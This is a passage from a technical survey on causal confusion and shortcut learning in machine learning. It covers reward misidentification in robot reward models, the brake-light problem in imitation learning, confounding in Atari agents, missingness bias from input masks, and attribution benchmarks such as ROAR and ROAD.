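Reward models for robots can also rely on irrelevant inputs, even though robots have no scoreboard. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated robot movements. The comparisons came from a known true reward, so the researchers could check the results.

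| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success of robot trained on reward model | Success of robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model scored this behaviour far above successful reaching (45.0 against 3.4), so poor training of the robot can't be the reason for it.

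The true reward for reaching depends on the distance to the target and the effort used, so the joint angles and speeds were distractors. Tien and colleagues removed these inputs a few at a time and trained new reward models. The robot performed better as more distractors were removed, but accuracy on new comparisons improved only slightly, so accuracy alone gave little reason to remove them.

Masking inputs wouldn't have solved the feeding task, because the reward model needs to know where the spoon is. In most of the training examples the spoon approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's instead of a smaller distance. The robot then moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. More varied examples would be a better remedy.

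### The brake light

In imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations and may never receive a reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, trains a network to predict the expert's action from what is in view.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. The first network's input shows the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

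An invented example shows why testing on recordings doesn't reveal this. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver makes ten stops, braking for 20 frames each time. The light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after each stop ends, so it is right in 98% of frames. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has braked.

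The two drivers are an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues report no experiment with them. The hazard on the road causes both the braking and the light, so the two occur together in the recordings. This has become a standard example, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* also retells it. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that the problem is also called the latching problem, because the imitator latches on to traces of earlier actions.

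#### Experiments with the previous action

De Haan and colleagues ran their experiments on simpler tasks, including Pong and two other Atari games. They trained some imitators on the original screens and others on screens with an added number showing the expert's previous action. Both groups had identical networks and demonstrations. In Pong, the imitators that saw the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but earned less reward when they played. Across the tasks, imitators with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did.

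This is worse than the usual problem with test sets, which merely fail to reveal a shortcut. Here the held-out recordings favoured it.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint results from an earlier study of driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One network received an overhead view, and the other received that view and the car's recent path. The study compares them by perplexity, which measures how poorly a network predicts the expert's actions, so lower is better.

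| | Perplexity on held-out recordings | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without recent path | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

Again, the network with more information predicted better but drove worse. It did worse on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied a lot, with standard deviations of 5.72 and 2.55. The results don't show exactly what the first network used from the path. It plausibly copied the car's previous movement, but nobody had masked that information separately.

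#### Searching for the right mask

Hiding the dashboard is easy once someone suspects the light. De Haan and colleagues wanted to find the right mask automatically. They describe each mask by a list G of ones and zeros, one for each input variable, and train a single network

π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X ⊙ G sets the hidden variables to zero. Training uses a random mask each time, so masked inputs aren't unfamiliar to the network, and G tells it which variables are missing. The researchers then let the network play under different masks, record the total reward for each game, and use a linear regression to estimate whether each variable helps or hurts.

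Playing is essential because correlations in the recordings can suggest the wrong cause. In a task where a car has to climb a hill, the previous action shared 0.654 bits of information with the expert's next action. That was more than one of the two genuine causes shared (0.377 bits) and slightly less than the other (0.707 bits).

After a few dozen trial games on the two simplest tasks, the search found the correct variables and performed nearly as well as imitators that had never received the previous action. For Atari, the researchers first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, because the method needs variables that can be hidden separately. In Pong, the method performed as well as imitators trained without the number printed on the screen. When the researchers varied only the compressed values that the search had rejected and converted the results back into images, the printed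 number changed while the ball and paddles stayed the same.

Training with random masks and then playing with everything visible worked less well, so the gain came largely from choosing the right mask. The method's weakness is that it needs a simulator or an expert to consult. Trying out masks that hide pedestrians would be dangerous in a real car. *GABRIL* (2025) instead guides the imitator towards the causes of the demonstrators' actions, using records of where they looked while demonstrating the task.

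### When the demonstrator can see what the learner can't

Masking the dashboard is safe because the human driver doesn't use the brake light to decide when to brake. If a demonstrator uses the hidden part of the input, masking it from the learner creates a new problem. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) studied this in 12 Atari games in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A strong agent saw the full screen as it played, and a second agent learned from those games with part of the screen masked.

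In their Pong example, the mask hides the opponent and the score. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. The learner can't see the opponent, so central shots look better to it than they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central shot wins 90% of the time when the opponent is in a corner and 10% otherwise, and that the opponent is in a corner half the time. Central shots win 90% of the time in the recordings, but a learner that always plays them wins only 50% of the time. The opponent's hidden position is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the demonstrator's action and the result.

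Li and colleagues respond with a pessimistic version of DQN called Causal-DQN. For a situation s and an action x, it learns a lower limit on the reward the agent can expect:

Q(s, x) = P(x | s) [R + γV] + P(not x | s) [a + γV_min].

P(x | s) is how often the demonstrator chose x in that situation, R is the average reward that followed, and V is the average value of the next situation. For the times when the demonstrator chose something else, the formula uses the lowest possible reward, a, and the value of the worst possible next situation, V_min. In the Pong example, if we count only the immediate result and set a to 0, a central shot gets 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45. This is slightly below its true value of 0.5, whereas averaging the recorded results gives 0.9.

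The table gives average scores for some of the games after 1 million training steps. Of the two ordinary DQNs, one learned from its own play on the masked screen and the other from the demonstrator's games. Scores in the last row are scaled so that random play is 0 and the demonstrator is 1.

| Game | Hidden from the learner | Demonstrator | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
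| Pong | Opponent, score | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | Right half of the ring, score, time | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Gopher | Gopher's tunnel, score | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Breakout | Score, lives | 219.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Seaquest | Score, lives | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |
| Mean of all 12 games | | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the ordinary versions in every game and the demonstrator in seven. In Gopher, where the player defends carrots, the demonstrator followed the animal underground. The animal was hidden from Causal-DQN while underground, so Causal-DQN waited near the centre and moved when a hole appeared, which worked better. The Pong result confirms the earlier finding from the readable agents that a player can win without seeing the opponent.

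It is less clear that confounding explains why the ordinary versions failed. The DQN that learned from its own play also scored almost nothing, although no demonstrator's choices could have confounded its training. Li and colleagues note that it begins to improve after about 3 million steps, so it mainly needed more training. In Breakout, the mask hides only the score and the lives, which should have little effect on where the demonstrator moves the paddle, but the DQN trained on demonstrations scored only 1.2.

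Pessimism may help for a reason unrelated to the hidden read-out. A network that learns only from someone else's games can badly overestimate the value of actions that never appear in them, and Causal-DQN assumes worst-case values for those actions whether or not anything is hidden. Training both versions on the same demonstrations with the full screen visible would separate the two explanations.

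A second demonstrator exposed a limit of the method. It boxed in the right half of the ring, which the mask covers, and none of the learners made any progress. When Li and colleagues masked the left half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

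## Errors that the mask itself introduces

A network processes a mask like any other part of the picture, so the measured effect includes the network's response to the mask. A masking test can therefore mislead even when the mask covers exactly the right region.

### What a mask adds

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) divides a mask's effect into three parts: the loss of the hidden content, the colour the mask adds, and the mask's shape. A removal test is meant to measure only the loss of content.

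Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-50, scan a picture with small filters, many of which respond to sharp changes in brightness. The border of a mask often creates such a change. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blanked out a square in a photograph of a dog, some of ResNet-50's early filters responded strongly along the square's top edge, where the original photograph had no edge.

The colour of the fill can also suggest a class. With black fill, the network often mistook the prairie grouse for the black grouse, and the colourful bee-eater for a kite or a vulture. The black fill partly causes these errors, so an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the network can't recognise these birds from the uncovered part of the image.

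A mask cut to an object's outline can reveal what the object is. Sunglasses covered in black still look like sunglasses, and a grey obelisk covered in grey still looks like an obelisk. The network's accuracy on such classes held up fairly well under black or grey masks, which could wrongly suggest that it recognises sunglasses by the face around them. Some of the skin-lesion audits have the same problem because they left outlines visible.

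Balasubramanian and Feizi measured the effect of mask shape by cutting each object-shaped mask into quarters and moving each quarter to the opposite corner. This keeps the mask's area and colour but destroys its shape. It also uncovers parts of the object, so accuracy should rise. On average, accuracy rose less with black or grey fill than with layer masking, their own technique for making a network skip the hidden region. They conclude that the network had been using the outlines of the black and grey masks to get some of its answers.

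### The flatworm and the crossword

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) gave the name "missingness bias" to a systematic shift in a model's predictions caused by the mask and not by the loss of what it hides. In their main example, a ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of a flatworm. They then blacked out small square patches in three ways: at random, starting with the most salient, and starting with the least salient. The network classified the randomly masked image, whose scattered black squares look like a crossword, as "crossword puzzle", and the other two produced the labels "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling".

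They compared this network with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. The later layers can process any number of tokens, so an experimenter can delete the tokens for the hidden squares instead of using a fill. With the same parts of the flatworm picture deleted, the transformer answered "flatworm" twice and "sea slug" once.

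Jain and colleagues repeated the comparison on 10,000 ImageNet pictures, each divided into 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels. The two networks were similar in size, with 26 million parameters in the ResNet-50 and 22 million in the transformer. They used three measures.

One measure was how evenly the answers were spread over the 1,000 classes. If p(c) is the share of pictures that a network assigns to class c, the entropy of its answers is

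H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c).

With half of the squares blacked out at random, ResNet-50's answers were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's answers stayed roughly even. The entropy of the answers, H, is 6.9 when they are spread perfectly evenly. If half of all answers were "maze" and the rest were evenly spread, H would be about 4.1.

They also measured how often a network kept its original answer. ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when the least salient squares were blacked out first, while the transformer kept most of its answers with large parts of the picture missing. They then used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to measure how close each changed answer was to the original. Once a quarter of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new answers had little connection with the picture, but the transformer's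 were usually still related to it, as "sea slug" is to "flatworm".

Filling the masked areas with the average colour, a random colour or random noise instead of black gave similar results for ResNet-50. Blurring reduced the bias but left many objects recognisable. Very large squares also caused less bias than small ones, perhaps because they look less like a puzzle.

The main comparison changes both the network type and the removal method, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from deleting tokens. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested the transformer with blacked-out squares. It still did much better than ResNet-50, though not as well as with deleted tokens, so much of its advantage evidently comes from its design or training.

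#### When random squares do more harm than important ones

Balasubramanian and Feizi measured ResNet-50's accuracy as they hid more and more of each picture, using either squares or irregular segments that follow the boundaries in the picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the range from nothing hidden to everything hidden.

| Hidden pieces and fill | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
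|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, black | 18.1 | 34.0 | 58.2 |
| Squares, grey | 24.0 | 37.4 | 62.1 |
| Irregular segments, black | 39.5 | 12.4 | 76.7 |
| Irregular segments, grey | 46.3 | 13.7 | 78.7 |

Hiding the most salient parts of a picture first should reduce the network's performance most, and it does when the parts are irregular segments. When the parts are squares, hiding random ones reduces performance more. The salient squares tend to lie next to one another and form one large patch, whereas random squares form a maze-like pattern. Anyone who took the results for squares at face value would conclude that the network relied more on random parts of the picture than on the object.

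### A brain scan that turns "healthy"

Missingness bias can also produce errors that are easy to miss because they are more believable than "crossword puzzle". Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, blacked out patches of brain scans and found that a vision transformer's answers shifted towards "healthy", a believable result in a medical test, even when the tumour was still visible. The shift persisted when they left the central patches unmasked, where a tumour was most likely to be.

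They express the bias as a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers on masked and on unmasked inputs:

bias = Σ p_masked(c) ln[p_masked(c) / p_clean(c)].

Suppose a model calls half of the complete scans healthy and 80% of the masked ones. The bias is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19. If it called 55% of the masked scans healthy, the bias would be only 0.005.

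The bias measure has two limitations. If a mask turns ten "tumour" answers into "healthy" and ten "healthy" answers into "tumour", the bias is zero, although twenty answers have changed. And a mask that covers the tumours themselves should produce more "healthy" answers, so a high bias doesn't by itself prove that the fill caused the change. Leaving the central patches unmasked was a sensible check for this.

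*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes token deletion as a way to remove parts of a picture without causing missingness bias, and the ImageNet results largely support that. But a transformer can still show this bias if the experimenter blacks out the patches instead. Sridhar and colleagues also found, on two sets of medical records, that XGBoost, a decision-tree program, could show more bias with its built-in support for missing values than without it.

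### Explanations built on masked pictures

LIME, the method that highlighted snow behind the wolves, hides random combinations of patches, so it gives the network scattered masks that look like a crossword. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, using 1,000 masked copies of each picture, and checked whether it ranked the same patches highest. For ResNet-50, explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones did. Deleting tokens requires no fill colour, so the transformer's explanations could not disagree in this way.

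A popular check on explanations hides the highest-scoring squares and counts how many answers change. They then ran this check on each network with four sets of scores: its own, those of a second network of the same design, those of a network of the other design, and random scores. For ResNet-50, answers changed at about the same rate with all four sets. For the transformer, answers changed fastest with its own scores and next fastest with those of the second transformer.

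The ResNet-50 result doesn't prove that the network's explanations are worthless. If blacking out almost any set of squares changes the network's answer, the check can't distinguish even a perfect explanation from a poor one. Retraining the network on masked pictures made the four sets distinguishable.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also compared LIME's scores with the outline of the object in 512 pictures, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. With small squares, the match was 0.02 for black fill, 0.08 for grey and 0.25 for layer masking. A better match is only indirect evidence of a better explanation, because a correct explanation of a network that relies on the background should not match the object.

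### Two false results

Missingness bias can make a network seem to depend on a cue it doesn't use, because almost any mask would have changed the answer. It can also hide real reliance on a cue when the fill happens to push the network toward the same class as the cue.

The same mask can hide a cue that the classifier uses and make an irrelevant region look important. In an invented example, a black patch anywhere on a brain scan adds 0.20 to the classifier's probability of "healthy", and a hospital tag, which the classifier has learned to use as a shortcut, also adds 0.20. The classifier gives a tagged healthy scan a 0.75 probability of "healthy". When the experimenter blacks out the tag, removing the tag lowers that probability by 0.20 and the patch raises it by 0.20, so it stays at 0.75 and the tag looks unused. On a scan with a tumour, blacking out an empty corner lowers the probability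 of "tumour" from 0.75 to 0.55, so the corner looks important.

Masking the carton watermark could produce the same kind of false negative. If an experimenter hid the Chinese characters under scattered black squares, ResNet-50 might still predict "carton", because that is one of the classes it tends to predict for pictures with black squares.

Jain and colleagues' test on everyday scenes shows that a false result can be hard to recognise. They removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether two networks still listed the same other objects. For ResNet-50 they blacked the people out, and for the transformer they deleted the tokens showing them. ResNet-50's lists changed more. The black fill may have caused the larger change, or ResNet-50 may have relied more than the transformer on people as a clue to objects such as tennis rackets. Blacking out an equally large area without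 people would help to separate these explanations.

### Subtracting the effect of a control mask

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a classifier gets 90 of 100 tagged photographs right. It gets 60 right with the tag masked, and 68 right with a control mask of the same size and fill in the opposite corner. Accuracy falls by 30 points in the first case and 22 in the second, but the 8-point difference is not necessarily due to the tag.

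Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, provide a way to check this reasoning. They treat any fall in accuracy as the sum of two parts, the information lost (I) and the artefact (A), which is the harm done by the mask itself:

I_tag + A_tag = 30

I_control + A_control = 22.

If the artefact is equally large in both places, subtracting one line from the other gives I_tag = 8 + I_control. The tag's share is 8 points if the control region contains nothing useful, and more if the control mask also hid something useful, such as part of a horse. The tag's share is therefore between 8 and the full 30 points.

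Comparing the mask over the tag with a control mask assumes that the two masks do equal harm by themselves. A black square may do more damage on bright sky than on dark grass, or near the centre than in a corner. If covering the tag causes a 30-point drop and the control mask causes a 22-point drop, the comparison attributes 8 points to the tag. But if the mask over the tag does 28 points of harm by itself, the tag accounts for only 2.

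Brocki and Chung faced a similar problem when they compared masks over the most and the least important pixels. To find out whether the two patterns themselves did different amounts of harm, they placed masks made for one picture on unrelated pictures and shifted them by a random distance. Any remaining difference was unlikely to come from the content. An experimenter testing the tag can place both masks on photographs that never had one. If accuracy on those photographs falls by 25 points with the mask in the tag's corner and by 22 with the control mask, 3 of the 8 points probably come from the position and the other 5 from the tag.

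Simple subtraction also ignores overlap. If the classifier gets a photograph wrong under any mask, hiding the tag can't add a second error. In the original example, the classifier gets 68 photographs right under the control mask and 60 under the mask over the tag, so losing the tag removes about 12% of the 68 correct answers. If it would remove the same share of all 90, its effect without any artefact would be 10.6 points.

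The 8-point difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the classifier gets 18 photographs right only under the control mask and 10 right only with the tag masked. If the two masks were equally harmful, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. With ten times as many photographs and the same proportions, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

A control mask can also correct for a fill that favours the cue's class. On the tagged healthy scan, a black patch away from the tag would raise the probability of "healthy" from 0.75 to 0.95, while a black patch over the tag would leave it at 0.75. The difference of 0.20 between the two masked scans is the tag's true contribution. This correction fails if the classifier is already almost certain, because a probability of 0.98 can rise by only 0.02 and the comparison would miss most of the tag's contribution.

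#### Control masks in practice

Chest X-ray tests by Haynes and colleagues show how much a control can change the interpretation of a masking result. Covering a random region with a box reduced the performance of their small four-layer network three quarters as much as covering the lungs did. The random box made no difference to DarkCovidNet, so the box itself probably caused little of that model's drop in performance when it covered the lungs.

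*Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares targeted masks with random ones on several datasets. In every case but one, a ResNet on skin photographs, masking the regions that seemed relevant to the task lowered accuracy more than masking random regions. When the researchers used a finer grid of 56 × 56 cells, random masks sometimes lowered accuracy more than targeted ones. They suspect that the masked pictures had become too unlike the training data, and they call their masking tests inconclusive. The reversal resembles the one in Balasubramanian and Feizi's results for squares, and it suggests that a random control mask should cover the same area as the targeted mask and be equally scattered.

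### Errors in tests on agents

When an agent plays a game, masks can mislead in all these ways and also cause errors that build up over time. Researchers have measured some of these effects, but others are only plausible.

#### Small changes that grow

If masking one frame changes an agent's move, the agent sees a different next frame, and so on for the rest of the game. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly such differences grow, although they slightly changed the simulated state rather than masking it. In one case, they changed the starting angle of a walking robot's torso by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the robot's movements had clearly diverged, and its total reward varied considerably.

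Their measure is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ. Two games that start a tiny distance d apart are about d·e^(λt) apart after t steps, until the difference is too large to keep growing at that rate. With a hypothetical λ of 0.1, a difference grows about 150-fold in 50 steps and 22,000-fold in 100. If λ is negative, the difference shrinks.

Young and Pugeault tested three training algorithms on seven control tasks. In the four complex tasks, which involved walking, running or standing, λ was positive for all three algorithms. In the three simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole, λ was negative for two algorithms and slightly positive for the third. Rewards in these simpler tasks were stable with all three algorithms.

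Masked frames seem likely to have similar effects, though this study did not test that. If they do, even an irrelevant mask could lead to a completely different score in a complex game, so a single masked game proves very little. An experimenter needs the average over many games, and a control alteration to show how much scores change when nothing important is hidden. In a simple task, the experimenter may instead miss an agent's reliance on the hidden cue, because the agent may recover from one bad move so quickly that masking a single frame does not change the score.

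#### Patches that look like objects

Greydanus and colleagues used a blur instead of a grey square because an agent might take the square for a grey object. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) found that a blur can cause the same problem. Some of the agents in that study, which used a camera to steer robot arms towards a target, sometimes mistook the blurred spot for the target. Dai and colleagues didn't count how often this happened, but they switched to filling the hidden spot from an average of many camera frames.

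In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) measured how much the choice of fill matters. They covered the whole screen, uncovered the pixels in the order given by a saliency map, and scored how quickly the agent's estimate of its future reward recovered. A good map should score high. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map made with black squares scored 3.08 when the covered pixels were black, against 0.53 for a random order. When the covered pixels had random colours, the same map scored only 0.54, against 0.85 for a random order. A map made with grey squares scored 2.98 when the covered pixels had random colours, but did about as badly as a random order when they were black.

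These scores varied a lot from screen to screen, but the same reversal occurred in Frostbite. The fill colour therefore affects which pixels look important. Black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black square makes an object seem to disappear, whereas a grey square can look like a new object.

An agent may fail when an object is hidden because it needed to see the object or because the strange picture confused it. When Dai and colleagues made the robot arm invisible, seven of their eight types of agent reached the target in no more than 2.3% of attempts, compared with at least 65% normally, and the researchers could not rule out confusion as the cause. The eighth type, which had sensor readings of its joints and had trained with randomly changing colours and textures, still succeeded in 92% of attempts, so it evidently did not need to see the arm. Hiding the Pong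 opponent left the same two explanations open.

#### Frames and memory

Many Atari agents receive the last four screens together, which lets them detect the ball's direction, but a mask can interfere with this. If the experimenter masks only the latest screen, the ball appears in the first three screens and a patch appears in the fourth, which the network might treat as a sudden movement. If a square follows the ball through all four screens, it hides the ball's appearance but still reveals its position and direction. A fixed square avoids both problems, but the ball seems to vanish when it passes behind the square. These effects are inferred from how the agents work, not from measurements.

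An agent with recurrent memory, which carries information from one step to the next, may be able to fill in what a mask hides, so that a cue the agent relies on looks unused. Dai and colleagues note that such memory is a common remedy when a robot's own arm blocks the camera's view of an object. Memory may also be why the Pong agent tested by Greydanus and colleagues barely responded to a blurred ball, but nobody has shown this.

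Hiding the cue in every frame would prevent the agent from remembering it. Another option is to switch off the agent's memory. Dai and colleagues do this by holding the memory at its average value, because setting it to zero could give the later layers an input they never received in training, which would be a kind of missingness bias inside the network.

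## Ways of hiding a feature compared

A fill should remove the hidden content without making the picture unlike anything the network has seen. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested 11 fills for both properties, mainly on a ResNet-50. They measured removal by how much the network's class scores shrank as the fill covered more of the picture. They measured strangeness by the distance between the network's features for the filled picture and those for the most similar training picture. No fill did well on both, and those that removed the most information tended to produce the strangest pictures. Other remedies therefore change the model, its training or its output.

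### Constant colours, noise and blur

Painting over a region with one colour takes no preparation and only one extra run of the model. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring the hidden segments of a picture, including black, white, pink, and a random colour for each segment. All of them hid information well except filling each segment with its own average colour, which leaves a coarse copy of the picture that becomes more detailed as the segments get smaller. Filling with the average colour of the whole dataset doesn't have this problem, so "average colour" alone is an ambiguous description of a fill.

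Random noise also destroys the original values, but it adds fine texture that few photographs contain. In the test on aeroplane borders, it lowered the "aeroplane" score more than any other fill. A blurred picture looks more like an ordinary photograph, but even an illegible copyright tag may leave a pale smudge in the usual corner, and that smudge could be enough to produce the same classification.

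An easy check is to run the model on an image containing only the fill. If the fill is uninformative, the model should give all classes nearly equal scores. When Picard and colleagues tried this, the model confidently predicted a class for most of the fills. An experimenter who knows which class the model predicts from a fill alone can at least avoid using that fill to test a cue for that class.

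They also designed a separate fill for each network. A program searches for an image that makes every value in the network's second-to-last layer zero, so the final layer receives no evidence for any class. This fill gave a better balance than the standard fills between removing the feature and keeping the image from looking strange to the network. The method requires access to the network's internals and a new search for every model, and the search may not find the best image.

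### Deleting patches from a transformer

Vision transformers don't need a fill, because the experimenter can delete the tokens for the hidden squares. This requires only a small change to the program that runs the model. In tests by Jain and colleagues, vision transformers with deleted tokens largely avoided the errors that black squares cause in a ResNet-50.

The experimenter can only delete whole patches, though. A tag 20 pixels high touches at least two rows of 16-pixel patches, so deleting it also removes at least 12 pixel rows of its surroundings. The experimenter therefore still needs a control deletion of the same size elsewhere. The method also does not work on ordinary convolutional networks, for which layer masking is the nearest equivalent.

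### Training with random masks

Masked pictures are no longer unfamiliar to a model that has seen many of them in training. Jain and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer with half of each picture's patches removed at random. The retrained ResNet-50 kept its original answers under masking much more often than the standard one. The transformer behaved about the same as before, so retraining was unnecessary with token deletion.

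Training with masks requires a full training run and produces a new model. Because half of the picture was often hidden during training, this model may rely less on any single cue than the network under investigation. In the carton tests, for example, the ResNet-50 trained with random squares hidden gained somewhat less from the watermark than the standard one. Training with masks is therefore most useful to developers who do it from the start, because the model they test is then the one they deploy.

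### Removing and retraining

Hooker and colleagues made retraining the basis of a benchmark for attribution methods, called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It works as follows:

1. Train a network on ordinary pictures, then use an attribution method to score every pixel in every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace the highest-scoring 10% of the pixels with the dataset's average colour.
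3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Do this five times and take the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.
5. Compare the results with those for pixels chosen at random.

If the attribution method has found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall faster when those pixels are removed than when random ones are. Random removal is a demanding baseline, because networks retrained on ImageNet still reached about 64% accuracy with only a random tenth of the pixels. Three popular gradient-based methods did no better than random choice, and usually worse. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine many noisy copies of an attribution map, did much better. The study used 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs.

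#### The objection that it is a different model

*GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR scores retrained models, so it indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset, not the features the original model used.

A small experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to argue for retraining illustrates the objection. They made a dataset with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and removed the 12 uninformative features first. The original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone. They conclude that testing without retraining gives misleading results.

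The formula for the data suggests another explanation. All 16 features share a source of noise, so a good linear model can use the 12 supposedly useless ones to cancel the noise in the other four. These 12 are suppressor variables, and the original model did depend on them. Retrained models could cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. The results with and without retraining are both correct, but only the result without retraining describes the original model.

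### What the mask's outline reveals

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a second problem with retraining in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the experimenter covers it in grey. A network retrained on the covered pictures can still answer correctly from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy stays high, so the benchmark gives the method a bad score even though it found the object.

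Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the altered picture, and let I stand for the information, in bits, that one thing gives about another. The benchmark's result depends on I(x′; C), which splits into three parts:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′).

The first part is the information the altered picture gives about the class to someone who already knows the mask. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask would add about the class for someone who has already seen the altered picture. A grey fill makes the mask plainly visible, so the third part is 0. In the left-or-right task, the total is then 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, enough for perfect accuracy. If the fill blended in so well that nobody could locate the mask, the third part would be 1 bit and the total would be 0.

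To measure how much information the masks themselves carry, Rong and colleagues trained networks on them as black-and-white patterns with no picture content. On CIFAR-10, with masks from one attribution method, accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with about 85% on complete pictures. Some of that information may come from the shape of the object, and some from the prediction of the network used to create the masks, which the masks can encode.

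The mask's outline may also explain why some attribution methods did worse than random choice in ROAR. A mask that traces an object's edges reveals information about the class that a random mask does not.

A fixed mask over the corner where a tag appears avoids this problem, provided the experimenter applies it to every picture. If only the tagged horse photographs get a grey square, a network trained on the pictures can learn that grey squares mean "horse".

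#### ROAD

Rong and colleagues developed an alternative called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), which uses a fill that is hard to detect and skips the retraining. Each hidden pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the hidden pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also hidden, ROAD solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise, because a network could otherwise learn to recognise the perfectly smooth areas.

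One study ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most important pixels first and then by removing the least important first. With a constant fill and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, so they were essentially unrelated. With the new fill it was 0.61, or 0.58 without retraining. Rankings with and without retraining were also similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

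The improvement was less consistent on Food-101, a collection of larger photographs. There, the new fill slightly reduced the agreement between the two orders when the researchers skipped retraining, as ROAD does.

#### Masks made of dots and masks made of blocks

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD doesn't remove. They retrained networks to recognise 200 bird species after hiding part of each picture. Accuracy was 71% when half of the pixels were hidden at random, but 28% when a single random rectangle covered half of the picture. With 90% hidden, the figures were 62% and 5%. Neither mask depends on any model, so a method can get a better score just by producing blocks instead of scattered pixels.

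They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods before using them to choose which pixels to remove. Blurring can't add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Some of the improvement may be real, since smoothing out random speckles may make a noisy map more usable. But Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best-scoring methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels, and this difference in shape could explain part of the two methods' advantage.

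The shape of a control mask therefore matters after retraining too.

### Inpainting

A generative model can fill the gap with invented content that matches the surroundings. Rong and colleagues also tried this, using a generator trained to complete CIFAR-10 pictures. The table shows an ordinary network's accuracy, without retraining, when one attribution method chose which pixels to hide. The network scored 84.5% on complete pictures.

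| Pixels replaced | Constant colour | Weighted average plus noise | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least important 10% | 74.3 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| Least important 50% | 57.6 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| Least important 90% | 46.7 | 56.7 | 33.0 |
| Most important 10% | 44.1 | 67.7 | 74.5 |
| Most important 50% | 14.7 | 45.6 | 66.6 |

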